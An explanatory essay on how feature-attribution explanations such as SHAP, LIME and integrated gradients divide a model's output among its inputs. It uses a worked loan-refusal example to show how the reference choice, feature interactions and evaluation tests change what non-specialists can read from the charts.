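# How much interpretation feature-attribution explanations need before non-specialists can use them

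## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and who is asked to read it?

A feature-attribution explanation is a set of numbers that divides one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs behind it. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people. A modern model may combine hundreds of inputs through millions of fitted parameters, and even its builders usually cannot tell from those parameters why it produced a particular output. Attribution is one of several responses to that problem, and a very common one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes it as one of the dominant interfaces between complex predictive models and the people who use them.

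In a simple example, a bank gives each loan application a score from 0 to 100. The *model* is the formula, fitted to records of past loans, that turns an application into a score. Its *features* are the items that go in, here only income and missed payments, and its *output* is the score. One applicant gets 30, while the average applicant gets 50, and the bank turns her down. The rejection comes with a chart of two horizontal bars, both running left from a zero line. The longer bar is labeled "income, −11" and the shorter one "missed payments, −9". These two numbers are *attribution scores*, and they add up to −20, which is her score minus the average.

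Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote the general form of this sum as

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M,$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for this case, each of $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ is the attribution score of one feature, and $\phi_0$ is the starting point. For the applicant, 30 = 50 − 11 − 9. The starting point of 50 is the *reference*, and the bars mean nothing without it. If the bank had compared her with the average *approved* applicant, at 65 say, the two bars would have had to share out −35, although neither she nor the model had changed.

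Banks in the United States have a practical reason to be interested in such charts, because a creditor who refuses a loan there must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to pick those reasons by their attribution scores.

### The usual displays

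For data in columns, such as loan applications, the display is normally a bar chart like the one above or a waterfall chart, which lays the same bars end to end. The applicant's waterfall would start at 50, drop by 11 to 39 for income, then drop by 9 to 30 for missed payments. Whoever draws the chart chooses the order of these steps, so they are not a sequence of events, even though they can look like one.

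Explanations for text usually colour the words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) did this for a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Green words counted towards Christianity and magenta words towards atheism, and a bar chart alongside showed the most important words. The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but the coloured words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism".

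For images, the display is a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the picture, and readers can easily miss differences in what these maps show. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) shows the size of each pixel's score but drops the sign, so a bright pixel is one to which the output is sensitive, in either direction. Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept only the patches that counted in favour of a given label and greyed out the rest. When an image network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", the fretboard stayed visible, which made the mistake understandable. This kind of display leaves out evidence against the label, so the loan applicant's chart would be empty if it were drawn the same way for the outcome "approve".

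### Where the scores come from

The oldest of the three best-known approaches uses gradients, which measure how steeply the output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed this for single decisions of any classifier, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image networks in 2013. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, hides random selections of words or image patches and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, reveals the features' values one at a time and averages the resulting change in the expected output over every possible order. A calculation like this would produce the −11 and the −9.

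Of these three, only SHAP guarantees the sum shown in the applicant's chart. So the same two bars and numbers can mean different things depending on the software that drew them.

### One case, many cases, and changed cases

The applicant's chart is a *local* explanation, meaning that it concerns one output. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many cases, such as the average size of the income score across all of last year's applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Missed payments might have little effect on average across the bank's applicants, because few have any, and still take 9 points off this applicant's score. Someone who concludes from her chart that the bank "cares more about income than about payment history" is generalising from one case without evidence that the others are similar.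 As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing several local explanations together, with an algorithm choosing cases that cover the important features without repeating each other.

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with a somewhat higher income and one fewer missed payment, the applicant's score would have been 46 and the bank would have approved the loan. The two bars do not show this, because they compare her with the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from counterfactual explanation and also from causal analysis, which examines how the output would respond if somebody intervened on a feature. They say that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

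*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) points out that the person who has been refused also needs to know what she can change, such as her debt. An attribution method scores features she cannot change, such as her age, in the same way.

### The readers and their questions

Several kinds of people may find the applicant's chart on their desk. Four of them matter most here, and each brings a different question.

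| Reader | Question | What the two bars offer |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | What can I change? | Two places to look, with no amounts |
| The ethicist | Is this fair? | Which features lowered the score, but not whether they should have |
| The policymaker or regulator | Is this acceptable across cases? | One case |
| The developer | Is there a bug? | A clue, if a feature that ought to be irrelevant has a large score |

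The boundaries between these groups are not settled. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) defines ethicists as people concerned with the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems, including policymakers, commentators and critics. It also allows one person to belong to several groups, such as a criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it in her own research and worries about its effects on society. Amarasinghe and colleagues, drawing on their work in over a hundred public-policy projects, group policymakers with regulators, as the people who decide whether an agency should adopt a model or who audit it afterwards. This grouping seems more useful for reading a chart, because regulators have to judge a practice as a whole, not just object to a single decision as an ethicist can.

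Their scheme also includes a reader who is missing from the table, the official who acts on the output. This may be a social worker, a health worker or, in the bank, a loan officer, who wants to know whether to follow the model in a given case. The scheme has no separate entry for the ethicist, and it mentions bias only as one of the errors a developer should look for.

Attributions serve developers best. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. Investigators may take a long time to rule that an incident was unjustified, and if that later ruling gets into the training data, the model learns from information it will not have in real use. A large score for the feature "case state" would reveal the error. The developer could then fix the data and retrain the model, which none of the other readers can do. *Human-Centered Explainable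 AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that much of the technology was developed primarily to help developers and researchers inspect models, and that it can be unclear how well it meets other people's needs.

Non-specialists often want to know things that a feature attribution doesn't show. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* drew on interviews with 20 designers to collect more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, in nine categories. Many concern the system's performance, its data or the scope of its output. A rejected applicant might reasonably ask how often the system is wrong, and a bar chart of feature attributions can't answer that. *Information That Matters* (2024) reversed the usual procedure by having AI novices whom an algorithmic decision could affect ask their own questions about the system and giving them spoken explanations in reply.

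Readers may not understand even the names of the features. In the police example, a ranking officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but cannot use "positive first principal component of arrest data". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, argues that end users cannot immediately understand material meant for developers, such as a model's mathematical weights, and that a right to an explanation may then have no practical value. Regulators and auditors, however, may require formal and rigorous documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

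### Faithful, plausible, comprehensible

Whether an explanation is any good depends on which of three properties one has in mind.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it by the model's "true reasoning process". Shanklin and colleagues ask that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is easier to observe than its reasoning. But they show that existing tests can still rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

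*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Medical researchers often measure it indirectly. For example, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from US Food and Drug Administration staff, scores a heatmap as plausible when it overlaps with the area a radiologist would mark.

*Comprehensibility* is how well readers can say what an explanation conveys and what it does not. The nearest term in Lago and colleagues is "interpretability", the extent to which someone who is not an AI expert can extract and understand the information in an explanation. An applicant who correctly reads out "income, −11" but expects to get 11 points back after a pay rise has understood what the chart conveys but not what it doesn't.

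An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the bank's model now has many more features and has learned a quirk of the old records, so that the applicant lost all 20 points because she applied at three in the morning. The bank might send her a printout of four hundred coded inputs with "V217: −20" on the ninth page. The printout is faithful, because V217 is the hour of application, but she cannot tell what it means and has no reason to find it convincing. The bank might instead send a letter that attributes the loss to her "repayment capacity index" and "behavioural stability". A loan officer would probably find the letter convincing, but could not say what either index contains or with whom the bank is comparing her, and the model used neither. Or the bank might tell her in a plain note that, compared with the average applicant, the length of her surname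 lowered her score by 20 points, and that this does not mean a shorter name would raise it. Anyone could restate what this note means and what it leaves open, but it is false of the model and nobody would believe it.

The correct notice, "hour of application: −20, compared with the average applicant", would be faithful and comprehensible, but most people would find it absurd. It would seem absurd because the model is, which is what a reader ought to discover. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar case by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The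 same students answered both times, and there was no control condition in which people simply looked at the pictures again, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it.

The opposite combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case of all. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image models so that their explanations would highlight more sensible parts of the image, and found that gains in plausibility did not imply that the models relied less on shortcuts like the snow.

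Studying the chart more closely will not show a reader whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

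## What does an attribution score say about the model?

The loan applicant's chart gives −11 for her income and −9 for her missed payments. To calculate the income score, software has to work out what the model would have returned without her income, but most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore replaces her income with other applicants' incomes, runs the model on each of these made-up applications and averages the outputs.

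### Dividing the twenty points

The reference group here is all applicants. If the software replaces both of her values with values from that group, the model's average output is 50. If it keeps her income and replaces only her record of missed payments, the average is 44. If it keeps that record and replaces only her income, the average is 46. With both of her own values, the model outputs her actual score of 30.

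A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature switches from borrowed values to hers, taken over every order in which the features could switch. The formula, which Lundberg and Lee took over from game theory, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have borrowed ones, so the bracket is the change when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the chance that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Two features have only two possible orders, and each fraction is ½:

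$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(44-50)+(30-46)] = -11$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(46-50)+(30-44)] = -9$$

These are the two figures on her chart.

Her income subtracts 6 points when it switches first and 16 when it switches second, because this model subtracts an extra 10 points when low income and missed payments occur together. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. On their own, a low income subtracts 6 points and missed payments subtract 4. The Shapley rule splits the extra 10 points equally between the two features, so income gets −6 − 5 = −11 and missed payments get −4 − 5 = −9.

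That even split follows from four conditions that the rule imposes, and nobody could find it by inspecting the model. The scores must add up to the total, interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output must get zero, and if two models are added together, their scores must add too. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula meets all four. But as Sarpong and Commey stress, the proof takes $v$ as given, and much of the rest of this section comes from the different ways of choosing $v$.

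### What happens if she changes one thing

An ordinary income would raise the applicant's score by 16 points on average, not the 11 she might infer from the attribution of −11, since applications with her missed payments and other people's incomes score 46 and hers scores 30. An ordinary payment record would raise it by 14 points (44 − 30), not 9. These gains add up to 30, although she is only 20 points below the average. Both gains include the whole interaction, because correcting either feature alone removes it. When features interact like this, no pair of numbers can both add up to the gap and give the effect of changing one feature.

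Even the 16 is an average over many other people's incomes. To find out what a $5,000 raise would do, somebody has to rerun the model with that amount added to the applicant's income. The bank can do this quickly, but she cannot work out the answer from her chart.

The problem does not arise in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee show that when the features of such a model are independent, the score is the weight times the feature's difference from its average. If the bank's model added half a point for every $1,000 of income and she earned $22,000 less than average, her score for income would be −11, and raising her income to the average would add exactly 11 points. Reading a score as the effect of a change therefore works for the simplest models but fails for the complex ones that people usually need explained.

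### Compared with whom?

Suppose the bank now compares her only with approved applicants, whose average score is 70. The average output is 60 with her income and their payment records, and 50 with her missed payments and their incomes. Her own score is still 30.

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(60-70)+(30-50)] = -15$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(50-70)+(30-60)] = -25$$

Missed payments now count for more than income, because approved applicants in this example differ from the whole pool mainly in their payment records. With their payment records instead of the whole pool's, her expected score rises from 44 to 60. With their incomes, it rises only from 46 to 50. A bank that had to name one principal reason for the refusal would name income if it compared her with the whole pool and missed payments if it compared her with approved applicants.

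The same happens with real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model on public credit data with ten features and explained its output for one applicant three times, each time against a different comparison group. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important feature and counted against the applicant. When the applicant was compared with those who had defaulted, income mattered less than the number of payments over 90 days late and the share of revolving credit in use. The share of credit in use lowered the prediction in the comparison with defaulters and raised it in the other two.

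Woźnica and colleagues give an example from football, in which a model estimated the market value of a goalkeeper whose reflexes were rated 82. That rating raised his estimated value when he was compared with all players, raised it by less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. They treat all three attribution scores as correct.

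*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference to fit the question. The reference would be all applicants for "Why did she score below average?" and approved applicants for "Why did the bank refuse her when it approved others?" This narrows the choice, but several references remain possible. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) considers using the median of the accepted applications or the nearest point at which the bank would have approved the applicant. The nearest point would show a refused applicant the smallest change she needs, but it differs between applicants, which makes it hard to explain to customers.

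*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) narrows the group further and compares one applicant, Ruth, with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. She asked for more money than they did on average, yet the loan amount got a slightly positive score. The length of the loan, about twice their average, counted against her instead. Anyone who only compared her figures with theirs would probably have blamed both the amount and the length.

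The Shapley rule does not determine which reference cases an applicant should be compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses two different policies for picking them from applicants who passed, and states that neither follows from the rule. Somebody at the bank has to choose the reference first, and the rule then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the features.

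Even a bank that has settled on a reference group may get slightly different bars each time it draws the chart. Exact scores require four averages for two features, 64 for six and more than a million for twenty, so software usually works from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation to the sampling of feature groups, the sampling of reference cases and the training of the model itself.

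### Which way to move

An attribution score doesn't show whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the model's output. People may still read a negative score as advice to increase the feature. For income that is often good advice, but it comes from the common and usually correct assumption that banks prefer higher incomes.

Suppose the model also uses the number of open accounts. It gives 20 points for four accounts and takes off 5 for each account above or below four. If the average across all applicants is 10 points, and open accounts do not interact with any other feature, each applicant's attribution score for this feature is her points minus 10.

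| Open accounts | Points | Attribution score | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −5 | Opening accounts |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Opening accounts |
| 3 | 15 | +5 | Opening one account |
| 7 | 5 | −5 | Closing accounts |

The applicant with one account and the applicant with seven get identical bars but need opposite advice. The applicant with two accounts gets no bar, even though having one more or one fewer would change her score by 5 points. The applicant with three accounts gets a positive bar but could still score higher.

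In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues warn against the same readings and prove that they fail for a broad class of methods that includes SHAP. The errors can matter outside lending too. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work. A zero score isn't enough to show that, just as it isn't enough to show that the applicant with two accounts can ignore them.

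### Features that move together

Borrowing values becomes awkward when features are correlated. Suppose the model uses only income, but the bank also records rent, which follows income exactly. The applicant again scores 30 against an average of 50. To find out what her rent contributes, the software keeps her rent and borrows an income, which it can choose in two ways.

The method can borrow the income from any applicant, whatever rent they pay. Keeping her rent then makes no difference to the average, so rent gets 0 and income gets −20. This is the *interventional* version. In the *conditional* version, the method borrows only from applicants who pay the same rent as she does. They all have her income too, so keeping only her rent brings the average down to 30, just as keeping only her income would. Each feature therefore gets −10, even though the model never uses rent.

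Both versions are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional version, then suggested a simplifying assumption that features are independent, which leads to the interventional version. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, supports both. The choice between them could determine the answer for someone checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic.

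*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested the two versions on loan applicants. It ranked each applicant's features by their scores, set the features to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional scores. But the test favours those scores because, like the interventional calculation, it changes one input and leaves the correlated ones alone. The result is good evidence about which inputs change the model's prediction, but weaker evidence about what an actual borrower could achieve, since she may find it hard to change her rent and her income separately.

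The interventional version also has a drawback. It runs the model on applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone on the minimum wage who rents a mansion, and the model's output for them is a guess because it had no similar training data. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about this. Some recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while others, working on risk management, object to these impossible cases. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one where the correlation is built in, as when two columns are functionally related.

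Another possible response is to score related features as a block, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does with six blocks. However, a block's score generally differs from the sum of its members' separate scores. Suppose a loss of 12 points occurs only when three features all have the applicant's values. Scored separately, each feature gets −4. If the bank joins two of them into a block, the loss is split equally between the block and the third feature, so the block gets −6, although its two members had a total of −8. A block's score is also less specific, since a bad score for "revolving credit" could reflect heavy use of the credit, a high balance or a low limit. The bank would have to say which in a refusal notice.

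### From one applicant to all of them

A regulator who asks how the bank treats applicants in general will often get a single ranking of features. The usual method takes each feature's scores across the training cases, drops the minus signs, averages the sizes and sorts the features by the result. Dropping the signs prevents positive and negative scores from mostly cancelling out, but it also hides which applicants each feature helped or hurt.

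The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across applicants. A feature that moves every applicant by 5 points has the same average, 5, as a feature that moves one applicant in ten by 50 points and does nothing to the others. The second feature may well decide the loan for that tenth of applicants.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows how average attribution scores can mislead, using a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average score size, at 0.73, while hours worked per week averaged 0.43. Yet capital gain was among the three most important features for only 20% of the people in the data, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by the distance between its highest and lowest scores, because a few people had unusually large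 losses. Averages can also hide the importance of a feature that matters only for one group, such as older patients.

Okeson and colleagues suggest showing several feature rankings side by side, including one based on how often each feature makes the top three. Seven machine-learning developers who tried this became less certain about what the model had learned. The researchers had hoped for this, because the developers' earlier certainty had come from the simplicity of the usual chart. The developers worried mainly about the time the method would take.

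### A simple model fitted nearby

LIME also runs the model on altered inputs, but instead of averaging the changes, it fits a weighted sum to the outputs and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each altered input in the fit by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They also limit the number of words or image patches in the sum so that a person can understand it.

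The four averages from the loan example show what this changes. Let the full application have a weight of 1, the versions with one feature hidden ½ each, and the version with both hidden ⅕. The best-fitting sum is then

$$55 - 13\,(\text{income}) - 11\,(\text{missed payments}) = 31.$$

The scores are now −13 and −11, the starting point is 55 instead of 50, and the total misses her real score by one point. With equal weights, the fit would give −11 and −9, the same as SHAP in this small case. If the weights fell off more and more steeply, the scores would approach −16 and −14, the effects of changing one feature at a time. The choice of $\sigma$ can move the score for income by up to 5 points, and a reader would not see this on a bar chart. Lundberg and Lee make the general point that LIME's weights are rules of thumb and do not reproduce the Shapley values.

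LIME reports the slope of a simple stand-in for the model near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in, a weighted sum, may be a poor fit if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Words or image patches can also be the wrong units for an explanation. For example, a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro" is responding to a tint that covers the whole picture, which a list of present and hidden patches cannot express.

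### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly with the input, as in most neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a single reference input $x'$, for example a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

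In practice the software takes between 20 and 300 small steps along the line and records the gradient for every feature at each step. It then averages each feature's gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's total change from $x'$ to $x$. The results add up to the output for $x$ minus the output for $x'$.

The gradient at the applicant's own values can understate how much a feature affected her score. Suppose the first few missed payments lower the score sharply and further ones hardly change it. For someone with many missed payments, the gradient is almost zero, although those payments have lowered her score a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give a numerical example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Adding up the gradients between 0 and 1 recovers the full 0.993.

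For the loan applicant, let $a$ run from 0 (the income of one reference applicant) to 1 (her own income), and let $b$ do the same for missed payments. The formula $50 - 6a - 4b - 10ab$ gives 50, 44, 46 and 30 at the four corners. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the applicant. The gradient for income is $-6 - 10b$, which averages −11, and the gradient for missed payments averages −9, so integrated gradients agrees with SHAP. If the last term is $-10a^2b$ instead, the four corners and the Shapley values stay the same, but integrated gradients gives −12.7 and −7.3. This is because integrated gradients depends on how the model's output changes between the reference and the applicant, while SHAP with a single reference case depends only on the corners.

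The straight line is also a choice, because any smooth path between the same two points gives the same total but usually divides it differently among the features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths meet all the conditions that justify the straight one, except possibly the requirement to treat interchangeable features alike.

The reference matters at least as much as it does for SHAP. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel scores zero because it matches the reference, however much the model relies on it. A reader shown the scores for a photograph of a black cat could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the cat. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-black reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one.

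The table puts the different calculations for the applicant side by side.

| Calculation | Income | Missed payments | What the income figure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all applicants | −11 | −9 | Average change on switching to her income, over both orders |
| SHAP, approved applicants | −15 | −25 | The same change, starting from approved applicants |
| LIME-style fit | −13 | −11 | Slope of a simple sum fitted near her application |
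| Integrated gradients, curved formula | −12.7 | −7.3 | Gradients added up on a line from one reference applicant |
| Changing one feature only | −16 | −14 | What her income costs, given her missed payments |

All five rows are arithmetically right, and a bar chart of any of them could have the title "Why we declined your application".

### The model's arithmetic and the world

These figures describe how a model calculates its score, not what causes people to default. For example, the attribution was right that the model deducted 20 points because the applicant applied at three in the morning. If she applies again at noon, her score will rise by 20, but she will be just as likely to repay as before.

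Real changes also seldom affect only one feature. If she gets a higher income by changing jobs, her time with her current employer drops to zero, which may offset part of the gain if the model uses job tenure. The word "interventional" can mislead here because it refers to changing a number in the model's input, not a person's actual circumstances.

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims they have found in published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. In their view, no standard attribution method supports any of these claims on its own. The first seems the most defensible, since a model does compute its output from its inputs, but the applicant's 11 points still depend on a reference and a rule for splitting the interaction.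 The third is the furthest from the evidence. To make it, a researcher would need a separate account of what causes what among income, debt and repayment, and reasons to believe it.

### What a report of scores should state

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy traces these differences to five choices built into every method in some form. Three, discussed above, are what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, and which path leads from the reference to the case. The fourth is which altered inputs count as nearby, which $\sigma$ controls in LIME. The fifth, for methods that pass a quantity backwards through a neural network layer by layer, is how each layer divides that quantity. Two methods that differ in any of these choices measure different things, so a disagreement between their scores may not reflect anything about the model.

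They turn this into a checklist of ten items. The first three specify the question:

- the model and the exact output that the scores divide
- what counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs and sizes
- the reference

Four more specify the method:

- how it treats absent features or picks altered inputs
- the path or the sampling plan
- the mathematical conditions that the scores satisfy
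- the error and randomness in the calculation

The last three concern evidence:

- whether the scores change when somebody scrambles the model
- a measure of faithfulness or stability
- the known weaknesses that apply to the case

The exact output matters because credit models often work in log-odds, where equal steps can change the probability by different amounts. A score of −0.5 lowers a probability of 50% to about 38%, but a probability of 90% only to about 85%. Someone who reads such scores as percentage points will misjudge both changes.

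Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an invented credit model to show how short a complete report can be. The scores divide a probability of default among 14 features and are computed with interventional SHAP, using 1,000 training cases as the reference. Under known weaknesses, they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect.

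The checklist is a self-described proposal for researchers and reviewers. In the same example, the entry "infidelity = 0.012" would mean nothing to the loan applicant. The items on the output, features, reference and treatment of absent features are easier to put into plain language. For her chart, they might become this caption: "These bars divide up the 20-point difference between your score and the average score of all applicants. We estimated them by replacing your details with those of other applicants. They do not show how many points you would gain by changing one detail."

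From a caption like this, the applicant can tell which comparison the bank made, but not why. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a reference is a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. That seems right for a research paper, whose readers can recompute the scores with another reference. The applicant can't do that. If the bank had used approved applicants as the reference, missed payments would have been at the top of the chart, and a caption naming that reference would have been just as accurate.

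## How is an attribution checked against the model?

The applicant's chart could also be wrong because of a software error or a poor approximation. Researchers can't look up the right scores inside a complex model, so they change something, such as the input, the training data or the model's weights, and see whether the result fits the explanation.

### Deleting features and restoring them

In a deletion test, the tester ranks the features by their attribution scores and replaces them one at a time with values from a reference, starting with the highest-ranked, recording the model's output after each replacement. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change a lot within the first few replacements. An insertion test starts from the reference and restores the case's own values in the same order.

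The applicant's chart ranked income (−11) above missed payments (−9). With all applicants as the reference, replacing her income raises her score from 30 to 46 and replacing her missed payments raises it to 44, so the chart passes the check. With approved applicants as the reference, replacing her missed payments raises her score more, so the chart fails.

| Reference in the test | Replacing income | Replacing missed payments | Ranking that passes |
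|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +16 | +14 | Income first |
| Approved applicants | +20 | +30 | Missed payments first |

The SHAP scores computed against approved applicants, −15 and −25, rank missed payments first. So each chart passes the deletion test that uses its own reference and fails the other one. If the bank reports that its explanations passed a deletion test, it has shown that the ranking fits the comparison it chose, but not that this comparison was the right one to show the applicant.

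Two tests can also conflict when they share a reference. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to a measure of default risk only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Suppose the bank may give two reasons for its refusal, and a tester compares two possible pairs.

| Reasons named | Risk removed by deleting only these | Risk remaining if only these stay |
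|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit use | 7 | 3 |

The deletion test favours the pair that includes credit use, because deleting that feature alone removes the whole joint effect. A keep-only test, which checks whether the named features are enough to produce the output, favours the pair that includes inquiries. The Shapley rule also selects that pair, because it gives credit use only half of the 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the entry for credit use were a mistake, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of the named items, but nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

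Some tests check the sizes of the scores as well as their order. One of them, infidelity, uses the scores to predict how the output will change and averages the squared errors. Adapted to the loan example, the SHAP scores predict a rise of 11 from replacing income, 9 from replacing missed payments and 20 from replacing both. The actual rises are 16, 14 and 20. The one-at-a-time figures of 16 and 14 are exact for single replacements but predict 30 for the pair. If the test replaces only one feature at a time, SHAP has an average squared error of 25 and the one-at-a-time figures have an error of zero. If it replaces both features as often as it replaces each one alone, SHAP has the lower average, about 17 against 33.

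Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that they differ in which comparisons they make, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim, and that this has to be determined from the setting. They argue for a reference close to the approval threshold when explaining a refused loan, because the notice should explain why the application failed and where it fell short. They find considerations on both sides about joint effects and leave the question open.

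### Inputs the model has never seen

When a deletion test removes part of a photograph, the tester has to fill the gap with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. They filled the gaps with noise, a single colour, scrambled or averaged neighbouring pixels, or partly filtered versions of the picture. The ranking of the methods changed depending on what filled the gaps.

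They also proved that this happens even for a linear model. Replacing a value with zero changes the output by the value times its weight, so the best ranking uses that product, which integrated gradients computes from a reference of zero. Adding random noise to a value changes the output, on average, in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. Both methods describe the linear model correctly, but which one scores better depends on whether the test replaces values with zero or adds noise to them.

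Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but apparently for a bad reason. The test starts with an image made entirely of filling, and about 80% of the final score came from steps where the image was still unlike anything in the model's training data. Picard and colleagues think the test mainly favours methods that quickly restore something recognisable. None of the common fillings both removed the information and left a natural-looking input. Picard and colleagues designed a filling that improved the trade-off between the two, but testers have to compute it separately for each model.

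A change in the output is hard to interpret when the input is unnatural. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may only be responding erratically to a strange picture. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this called remove and retrain. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on data with gaps, inputs with gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it.

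However, a test that retrains the model evaluates the new model rather than the original. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead, which follows income exactly in the earlier example. Accuracy would stay the same, and income would look unimportant even though the original model used only income. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often need explanations for models they cannot access, let alone retrain.

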